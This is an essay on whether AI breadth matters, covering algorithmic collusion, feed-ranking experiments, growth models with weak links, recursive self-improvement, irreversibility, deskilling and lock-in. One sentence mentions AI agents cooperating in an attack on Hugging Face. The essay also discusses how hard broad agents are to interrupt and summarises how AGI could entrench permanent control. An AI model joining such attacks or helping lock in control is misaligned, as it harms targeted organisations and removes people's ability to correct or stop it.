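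It isn't known which software each station used. If rivals bought the same product, it could have combined their data and coordinated their prices, much as a middleman can run a cartel. If they bought different products, the programs presumably learned to respond to each other, as in the simulations. A regulator might stop a shared product from coordinating prices by separating the stations' data, but that would not stop different programs from responding to each other.

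### One ranking system for a whole platform

One ranking system may choose which posts appear first for almost everybody on a social media platform, whereas a newspaper editor chooses the front page only for her own readers. If the ranking affects political opinions even slightly, the total effect could be large, but experiments have given mixed results on whether it does.

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change (Bocconi University, *Does X's algorithm push politics right*).

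That experiment tested only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed, which might already have influenced them. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from the newest-first feed to X's algorithm and of switching away from it. The experiment took place in 2023 and involved 4,965 active users in the United States, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

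People who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans considered important, such as inflation and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had little effect, likely because people kept following the conservative activists it had led them to follow. Gauthier and colleagues found no detectable effect on which party people supported.

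In a third experiment, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. They used a general-purpose language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democracy. Changing the position of these posts affected how people felt about their political opponents. The model's breadth made the experiment easier to set up, but users would have seen the same feed if a program built only for this narrow task had identified the posts equally well.

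These experiments show that ranking can change some attitudes, at least for a time, and that the effect depends on the platform and on what people saw before. They probably don't capture the full effect of scale, because each one changed the feeds of only a sample of users. If politicians write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger, for example, both groups in an experiment will see those posts, and comparing the groups won't reveal the change. The total effect could therefore be larger than the measured one, although the experiments don't show that it is.

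### What breadth adds

Narrow systems can thus cause mass errors, sudden crashes and higher prices, and can shift some opinions. The formula for correlated failures gives a rough idea of what breadth would add. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one system, split equally among pricing, purchasing, hiring and accounts, and each again fails with probability 0.001.

When all failures were unrelated, the standard deviation was about 3. If a separate narrow program does each of the four jobs, and failures have a correlation of 0.1 among copies of the same program but are unrelated across jobs, it is about 50. If one general system does all four jobs and the correlation is 0.1 throughout, it is about 100. In this example, copying accounts for the rise from 3 to 50, and using the same system for all four jobs doubles it.

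That is probably close to the most breadth could add in this example. A flaw in a general system's arithmetic might ruin the accounts without affecting its letters to job applicants. If the correlation between different jobs were only 0.02, the standard deviation would be about 63. Four narrow programs may also share flaws, especially if one company built them or they learned from the same records. A buyer could use a different general model for each job, but the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest this would help less than the buyer might hope.

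But it also matters which tasks fail together. If one system does both the purchasing and the accounts, it may make the same mistake in both, and the accounts then won't reveal the mistake as they normally would. Fifty failures in purchasing and fifty in accounts could therefore be worse than a hundred in purchasing alone.

Breadth also lets copies divide up a project with very different parts. In April 2026, Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, or about 90 hours each, and used roughly $18,000 of computing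 power.

Anthropic was testing its own product on a task with a score that the agents could try to improve. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents also had about ten times as many working hours, so the result may be due as much to running the agents in parallel as to their skill. Nine copies of a chess program couldn't have done this work, however fast they were, because it involved several different kinds of task. People with good narrow tools might have managed it, but they would have had to connect the steps themselves.

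Agents that share findings can also share mistakes and harmful plans, as OpenAI's agents did when they cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Separate copies of a pricing program can learn to keep fuel prices high, but they can't help each other break into a computer. Coordinated action across several fields requires either one system with broad abilities or a group of specialized systems that can work together.

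Breadth could also make such action harder to interrupt. In the Flash Crash, every E-mini order went through one exchange, so a five-second pause stopped them all. Agents that send emails, move money and write code use many services, and no single service could stop everything they do. The company that runs the agents may still be able to switch off every copy at once, which is an advantage over thousands of separately owned programs. But someone there has to notice the problem in time and be willing to stop all the useful work the other copies are doing.

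## Growth when some tasks or all tasks are automated

A company that automates nearly all its work can still be held up by the tasks it can't automate. Economists have built this constraint into models of growth, which are the most formal version of the claim that the breadth of machines' abilities matters. In these models, the effect of machines on an economy depends heavily on how many of the necessary tasks they can do, and doing a few tasks extremely well adds little.

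### Weak links

A weak link is a task that limits total output because other tasks cannot substitute for it. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold, and no improvement to the engines could have made up for that failure. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory of development, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

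How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even unlimited output from one task can't replace the others, just as a café with endless coffee still needs cups.

Suppose an economy's tasks fall into two groups, with outputs X and Z, and total output is

Y = [sX^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)Z^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

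If X, Z and Y all start at 1, then s is the share of income that goes to the first group of tasks. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = s/X + (1−s)/Z. If machines make the first group limitless and nothing else changes, s/X falls to zero and Y rises to 1/(1−s). For any σ below 1, the same step gives

new output ÷ old output = (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

| Share of the economy that becomes limitless | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
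|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.78 | 2.68 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 7.20 | 100 |

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited software would raise American output by only about 2%. Automating the last tasks adds far more, since going from 98% to 99% automation doubles output, as much as automating the first half of the economy does.

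These figures leave out the effect of workers and machines freed by automation, which would presumably move to the remaining tasks. If they all moved and were as productive there as those already doing the work, automating half the economy at σ = 0.5 would raise output fourfold instead of twofold. Weak links would still limit output, but at a much higher level.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 as its main value of σ, based on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Most of those studies find values between 0.3 and 0.7. The history of computers also suggests a low value. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share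 of their income on it as it got cheaper.

The formula does not depend on how many systems do the work. A single AGI that automated 99% of the economy would raise output as much as ten thousand narrow programs that together did the same. The model therefore supports the claim that the breadth of automation across the economy matters, whether or not any single system is broad.

### Wages just before the last task

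For workers, the difference between automating nearly all tasks and automating all of them can be even larger. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) defines AGI as AI that can perform every task people can. The paper ranks tasks by complexity, which it suggests measuring by the computation a machine needs to do them. In its model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, only people can do the tasks above it, and that level rises over time.

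Consider an economy with one unit of labour and three units of machines, in which σ is 0.5 and a unit of either does an automated task equally well. In Korinek and Suh's model, output and wages then change as follows:

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first because people can concentrate on fewer tasks while machines do the rest. Once more than half of the tasks are automated, too many people compete for the remaining work. When 75% are automated, some people might as well do the same tasks as the machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns. Wages can therefore fall long before automation is complete.

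Building more machines can prevent the fall in wages by making human work scarce again. With half the tasks automated, the wage in this example can be anywhere from 1 to 4, depending on how many machines there are. With 90% automated, the range is 1 to 100, and with 99% it is 1 to 10,000. Once machines can do every task, the only possible wage is 1, because employers have no reason to pay a person more than a machine costs.

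Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each period, but never all of them | Output and wages rise indefinitely, about as fast as in rich countries over the past century |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Output grows much faster, and wages collapse as automation nears completion |
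| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | Growth is about ten times that of business as usual, and wages collapse sooner |
| A burst of automation | Many tasks soon, followed by a long tail of harder ones | Wages collapse, then recover as more machines are built |

The dates are assumptions based on AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 guess that AGI was five to 20 years away. The useful result is that wages can rise forever if enough of the hardest tasks always remain unautomated, but eventually collapse if those tasks run out or nearly do, however much people save and invest.

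*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a set of slides from a talk at Stanford, applies similar reasoning to single jobs. Hinton advised in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, so a machine that reads scans makes the rest of their time more valuable. A taxi driver whose car can do the whole job has no other work left that could become more valuable.

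A society can also decide to keep some tasks for people even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough such jobs, wages can keep growing. Slowing automation could also benefit workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of its potential output. The effect of automation on wages therefore depends partly on whether people still have the authority to make these choices.

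### What machines have added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used a similar model to estimate how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm automates a task when machines become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm gains almost nothing at first. It gains later because machines keep getting better at the task, while people mostly don't. For example, a graduate without a computer is probably not much faster at inverting a matrix today than in 1950.

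Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved at the same rate but had never taken on tasks beyond those they did in 1950. At least 87% of the growth up to 2023 in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that adding workers and machines can't explain, would have disappeared. Machines would have become much better at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would have held the economy back.

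The estimate depends on knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no official statistics record this. Jones and Tonetti had a research tool in ChatGPT list the tasks and judge how far each was automated, which they call a "heroic measurement". The tool put the automated share at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually happened half as fast, the machines' advantage over people almost disappears. If σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the lost growth falls from 87% to 57%. The paper is a preliminary draft. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave a month earlier, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

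Even the lower figures suggest that automating new kinds of work was very important. But almost all the machines that did this work were narrow. Combine harvesters replaced people who threshed grain, and industrial robots took over welding in car factories. This history is therefore good evidence that broad automation matters, but not that it requires a general-purpose system.

### Two simulated futures

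Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, with machines that help to produce ideas as well as goods. New ideas improve the machines, which can then take over more tasks and help to produce more ideas. In one simulation, machines across the economy keep improving at their historical pace. In the other, they all improve as fast as machines in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

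At the historical pace, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. At the computer industry's pace, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes then grow without limit before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

These figures come from the March 2026 version. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in the slow simulation and much faster growth in the fast one. Growth in the fast simulation now reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post that disputes the model's assumptions.

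Each simulation can end in one of three ways: machines take over every task, leave 3% of tasks to people forever, or approach complete automation without reaching it. If 3% remain, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If none remain, growth explodes. But if automation continues at its historical pace, the three simulated paths look the same for the next 75 years.

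The simulations also show why it is hard to separate breadth from capability. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, the machines' tasks are no easier, but the machines improve faster, so they become cheaper than people at more tasks sooner. This greater breadth causes much of the extra growth, but it is itself a result of greater capability.

Past inventions give some support to the slow simulation. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the internet all spread through the economy, yet American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870. A widely used technology can thus change daily life without changing the growth rate. Jones also notes that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may merely do the same for a while.

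Some dangers could come quickly even if income grows slowly. In his working paper with the same title as the slides, Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make some risks arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to damage only one link.

### Objections to the simulations

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) doubts that we can learn much about AI from a model built on decades of past data. He was criticizing an earlier version of the model, but the later one has the same basic structure. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Real companies would concentrate on the tasks that hold them back. For example, a firm with unlimited software but too few electricians has a strong reason to find another way to wire buildings.

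He also suggests treating AI agents as a new kind of worker. In Jones and Tonetti's model, slow growth in the number of people and their skill is the main constraint on economic growth. If a company can add digital workers as quickly as it can buy computers, this constraint may be much weaker. AI could also change how research works by helping scientists combine earlier results or choose better experiments, but the model fixes these research relationships at their past values.

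These are good reasons not to treat 2.5% growth as a forecast, but they don't remove weak links. Targeted research will help most with tasks that are hard to automate because nobody has tried, and less with tasks that people have tried to automate for decades. Digital workers are useful only for tasks that software can do. Coey acknowledges that suggesting improvements is much easier than building a model that includes them.

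### Physical work

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and looking after a confused patient at night. Each requires a body or somebody's trust as well as intelligence. An AGI that matched people at cognitive work could still be unable to do most of these jobs.

Labour earns around two thirds of American income. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labour's share pays for cognitive tasks and that AI can perform those tasks in unlimited quantities. At σ = 0.3, output then rises by less than a fifth. In a later journal article, as Conversable Economist describes it, Jones assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and finds a gain of 19%, which matches the formula at σ = 0.2.

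As in the earlier example, these calculations leave out the displaced workers. If all the office workers in Jones and Tonetti's example moved into the remaining jobs and did them well, output would rise by almost half. That is a large gain, but income per person already grows by half about every 20 years at the usual 2% a year. On this evidence, AGI without robots would be a major economic event, but perhaps not one on the scale of the industrial revolution.

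An AGI might also help build the robots. Bayesian Investor argues that software can now learn physical skills well enough, so robots mainly need more data, computing power and ordinary engineering. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by around 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. People would then no longer be the weak links, σ would matter much less, and the remaining limits would be things like energy.

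The post forecasts more than its evidence supports. It relies partly on METR's time horizons, which come largely from software tasks, and assumes that the trend will carry over to physical work. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since a US government contest showed in 2005 that they were possible. However, engineers built most of those cars only to drive. If learning transfers from one physical task to another, their slow progress may be a poor guide to how quickly a general robot will learn.

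Robots would still need land, minerals and energy. Korinek and Suh find that such fixed resources can hold back growth and worsen the outlook for wages, because labor would no longer be scarce while the resources still would be. Laws and company routines can also limit growth, and software can't change them without people's consent.

### When machines do the research

Research deserves separate treatment because it can improve the machines that do it. A common equation for the growth of technology is

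g = θL^λ A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up growth. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth therefore requires more and more researchers, as it has in fields from agriculture to computer chips.

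If AI does all the research, better technology lets a company run more or better AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A, and g becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, each doubling of technology takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the values are reversed, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so growth slows even without human researchers.

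In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the condition is that doubling research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips unchanged, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. Past data leave it uncertain whether this holds, but the article reports a good chance that it does. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude that the feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* expects more friction, with agents repeating each other's work as their number grows, so progress would be closer to linear.

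Mathematically, if λ is even slightly larger than β, growth becomes infinite in a finite time. If the first doubling in the example takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years, each taking less time than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in this way unless the time each research cycle takes rapidly approaches zero. If every cycle includes a training run that lasts weeks, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, though it could still be very fast.

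### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the feedback loop in actual AI development. It multiplies three responses: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much effective research effort grows when AI models improve, and how much the models improve when the algorithms do. If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating even without more people or computing power. If it is less than 1, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration can't sustain itself.

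They measure AI models' abilities with an index from the research organization Epoch AI. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents came out. The loop is around three fifths as strong as it would need to be, though it seems to be getting stronger.

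Two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" in a separate note. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have published little of the data that would make the estimate more reliable. For example, there is no public data on how much of their research spending goes to running AI models as researchers.

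Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, but found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The weak-link formula suggests why both can be true. If 26% of research became limitless and σ were 0.5, output would rise by about 35%. Even if the researchers whose work Claude took over all moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by about 83%, still less than double. This is only an illustration, because leading a piece of work is far from making it limitless, and 26% of the work may not account for 26% of the cost.

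More intelligence won't easily replace some of the remaining tasks in AI research. Companies have to test ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments limit progress, a thousand brilliant AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for computing power. An attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power was inconclusive.

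AI also helps more with some parts of the work than with others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call "growth spurts". Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them need almost no computing power, the company can train the model with about half as much as before. Improving that process further then saves almost nothing. Some methods also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. A few months of rapid progress would therefore be weak evidence that the loop had become self-sustaining.

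### Whether narrow research tools could close the loop

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration of the algorithms, so a system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could in principle meet that condition.

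But a tool for one step of the research wouldn't be enough. A program that only speeds up existing code leaves people to choose the questions, design the experiments and judge the results. The program can improve while people work at the same pace, so their work comes to limit the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's agents to a robot that helps to pick apples, and note that many researchers think it takes only the low-hanging fruit. Models also failed at another necessary part of AI research when METR asked them to design new evaluations, none of which its staff found useful.

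A collection of narrow tools might cover all the steps of the research. A single system might too, but the more steps it covered, the more general it would probably have to be. A system with the full range of a researcher's skills would be narrow only in its subject. Someone who can read papers, write software, plan months of work and recognize a misleading result can usually do many other jobs too, so such a system might not stay narrow for long, if it was narrow at all.

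A system that is useful in many businesses also strengthens the loop by earning money that its maker can spend on chips and data for the next version. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback can help sustain an acceleration even if better algorithms alone are not enough. A tool useful only for research would earn much less, though a very good coding tool can earn a great deal.

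If only narrow capabilities accelerated, the same weak links would still limit growth in most of the economy. Computers already beat people at many well-defined problems, and AI might improve quickly at mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, without getting much better at nursing or negotiation. The narrow loop would matter far more if it found algorithms that could also be used to train a general system. People outside the company might then see little change in their own work until that system was ready.

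## What can be undone and what cannot

Rapid change is less dangerous if people can reverse its bad effects. A hospital that regrets buying a program to read scans can switch it off and have its doctors read them again, as long as they still know how. Many writers fear that a society could not do the same after handing most of its cognitive work to an AGI. Whether they are right depends on what makes a change hard to undo, and on whether a system's breadth affects this.

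### The value of waiting

Economists first studied this problem with land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) compares developing a natural area with preserving it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the simplest version. A planner can build on a piece of land now or leave it alone for one period. Buildings are permanent, and she won't know their future benefits until the second period.

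The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a government could use an AI system to run its benefits offices for two periods. There is an 80% chance that the system brings a gain of 10 in each period, and a 20% chance that it brings a loss of 30. By the second period the government will know which outcome to expect, whether or not it used the system in the first.

| Choice | Total if the system works well | Total if it does harm | Average |
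|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, and stop after one period if it does harm | 20 | −30 | 10 |
| Adopt now, with no way to stop | 20 | −60 | 4 |
| Wait, and adopt in the second period if it works well | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Most real cases fall between the first two rows. The Australian government could refund the money it had taken under Robodebt, but it could not help the people who had died. If the government in the example can undo a share r of its exposure after one period, adopting now is worth 4 + 6r, which beats waiting only if r is more than two thirds.

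A planner who forgot that she was going to learn something would choose permanent adoption. One period of use is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, so she would value waiting at 2 and permanent adoption at 4. Once she counts what she will learn, the value of waiting rises to 8. The increase of 6 is the option value, which is the value of information that she can still use because she hasn't committed. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since all these figures are averages. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have ignored it.

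Finance has a similar measure, the gain from being free to postpone an investment. Fisher argued that the two measures are equivalent, but the OECD cites later work that distinguishes them. In the example, the freedom to postpone is worth only 4, because a government that could not postpone would have adopted permanently and still expected 4.

Waiting is valuable here only because the government can learn whether a system is safe. If more time can't settle that, delay just postpones the gains.

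### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls it "lab learning" when people can discover a technology's harm without adopting it. He contrasts this with learning by doing, in which harm shows up only in real use. If the government in the example can learn only by doing, it learns nothing by waiting, and waiting is worth 2 instead of 8.

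Suppose, as in Gans's model, that the chance of discovering a real harm equals the share of offices that use the system in the first period. If the government can stop later, it should adopt the system everywhere at once, which is worth 10. Even if the chance of harm were 30%, so that each period of use lost 2 on average, a full trial would be worth 5, because the government would continue only if it found no harm.

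If adoption is permanent, using the system in a share x of the offices is worth 2 + 8x − 6x². The best share is two thirds, which is worth about 4.7. A larger share leaves too many offices stuck with the system if it turns out to be harmful, while a smaller one makes the government too likely to miss the harm and then adopt the system everywhere. If a trial in one office in ten were enough to reveal any harm, the plan would be worth 7.6, almost as much as learning in the lab.

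Gans thinks learning from lab tests works best for things that behave the same way in use as they do in the lab, such as drugs and building materials. It is less reliable when people change their behaviour in response to the thing being tested. For example, a short trial in schools might show that chatbots discourage students but miss new ways of learning that develop later.

Engineers can't test a general system in the lab on every job that people will find for it, so they have to learn more from real use than they would with a narrow system. If general systems are also harder to give up, people will depend on learning from use in the cases where the resulting mistakes last longest.

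### Adoption across a whole economy

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the problem to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's quality, because a system that writes better also writes better disinformation.

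In this model, every year without a disaster is good news. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and assume that if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance then falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and to about 3% after 40. The planner should let a sector switch when

extra output per year > μλη × loss from being stuck.

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive (0.05 a year), and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The loss from being stuck is the present value of what the sector could have produced with the old technology, minus what it produces with the new one after the damage.

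With η at one half and damage of between one and five times a sector's output, the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if its quality grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old technology, and almost 60 years if its quality grows by 3.8%. By the same formula, the faster technology should enter its first sector sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but reach the most dangerous sectors later. Those sectors should wait longer because a faster technology does more damage to any sector that is stuck with it, and a delay gives up relatively little when the gains will keep growing for so long. Sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt a faster technology sooner.

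Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A social media platform, for example, may profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest sector-specific taxes on the technology's use, or keeping it out of the riskiest sectors until there is more evidence that it is safe.

They describe the model as a first attempt, and little evidence supports the values they put into it. They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt the technology, which Gans calls lab learning. If harm showed up only in use, people would learn much less by waiting 40 years.

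The model is about a general-purpose technology, but its rule for when one sector adopts doesn't depend on what the others do. Hospitals would wait just as long for a technology that was useful only in hospitals, if it had the same growth, damage and chance of getting stuck. Breadth puts more sectors at risk, but it would justify more caution in each one only if η, the chance of getting stuck, rose as other sectors adopted. That could happen if, for example, the companies that maintained hospitals' old record systems closed, making it harder for hospitals to go back to them.

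### Lost skills

Neither model explains why people get stuck. One possible reason is that they forget how to do the work. Some of the best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many doctors now use a narrow AI program that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how Polish doctors who regularly used AI in colonoscopies performed without it. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced the program and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before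 the program arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large fall in a short time, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Nobody assigned the doctors to work with or without the program, so a change in the patients, the season or something else at the centres might explain the difference. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

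A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
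|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before it. The trial was larger than the Polish study and followed the same doctors after the AI was removed. But every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the estimated change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss of skill. A letter titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also cites a separate study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring.

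These two studies leave it uncertain whether the program weakens doctors' skills at all. Neither tested whether doctors who had lost some skill could regain it with practice, so they don't show whether such a loss is reversible. If a 6-point fall disappeared after a month of retraining, it would be harmful but not permanent.

The doctors in both studies still guided the camera and examined the bowel themselves, because the program only marks spots on a screen. A general system with a robotic arm might do the whole examination, teach the students and write the textbook. If hospitals used it for all three for a generation, there might be no experienced doctor left to retrain anyone. Here too, the danger comes mainly from how much work people hand over. Hospitals could require doctors to do some examinations without AI, just as pilots practise emergencies in simulators for a similar reason.

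### Organizations built around a system

An organization can also get stuck with an AI system even if everyone still remembers the old way of working. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) describes how this might happen. Managers redesign their reports around the system's output and cut the staff who used to do the work. Procedures for unusual cases fall out of use, and other software comes to depend on the system's data. Each change makes sense alone and makes the next one easier, but together they make the system harder to abandon. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if they turn out to harm learning.

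How much can be undone affects whether to adopt now or wait. Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example hands over only payment calculations and could undo 90% of its exposure. Adopting now is then worth 4 + 6 × 0.9 = 9.4, which is better than waiting. A general system makes it easier to hand over appeals, hiring and legal advice as well. If the agency did that and could undo only half of its exposure, adopting now would be worth 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, and it should wait.

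But a general system's breadth can also make it easier to stop using. If an agency relies on an unusual program built for one task, only the original supplier may be able to maintain it. A general system might be replaced with a competitor's in a few days, because both can follow the same written instructions. It could also write the manuals and train the new staff needed to return the work to humans. The agency might therefore depend less on any one supplier but more on AI as a whole.

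Gans suggests that governments should fund several different approaches to AI, including some that the market neglects. Without this funding, the alternatives may be too far behind to replace the leading design by the time people discover that it is harmful. He compares this with nuclear power, where early military needs favoured certain reactor designs over others that might have been safer or more efficient.

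### Weights and knowledge that nobody can recall

A stock exchange can cancel a mistaken trade, but a company cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, once other people have downloaded them. Even if the company deletes its own copy, anyone else who has one can still run the model or train it further.

Once public, a narrow model that helps design viruses would be as hard to recall as a chatbot, and so would a written recipe for a dangerous virus. When a release cannot be undone, the danger of the subject can matter more than the breadth of the system.

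Because a general model has such a broad range of abilities, people may also find some that its maker did not test before releasing it. If GPT-5.6 Sol's weights had been public, for example, anyone could have made the change in memory handling that nearly tripled its ARC-AGI-3 score, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn the model in response.

Some of the consequences may still be manageable. People can repair the security holes that a model finds, and a model that is dangerous this year may be harmless once defenders have better models. Publishing weights also stops a single company from controlling access to a system everyone depends on, which could be hard to reverse. A government that fears entrenched power more than misuse could reasonably accept a permanent release.

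### Entrenched control

Lock-in is a state of affairs so entrenched that later people can't change it in practice. Dictators have often tried to achieve this, but they age and die, their successors have different aims, and their soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI could remove these sources of change:

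1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed description of someone's values almost perfectly, because computers can keep many copies and correct errors. The description could be an AI system that later officials consult about what the founders would have wanted.
2. AGI could do the work of an institution without ageing or retiring. Its operators could compare each copy with the original and replace any that had changed.
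3. If most of the world's economic and military power supported such an institution, it could defend itself against rebels and rivals.
4. An institution like this could therefore pursue the same aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Their claim is only that this would be technically possible. Whether anyone would manage it, or want to, is a separate question.

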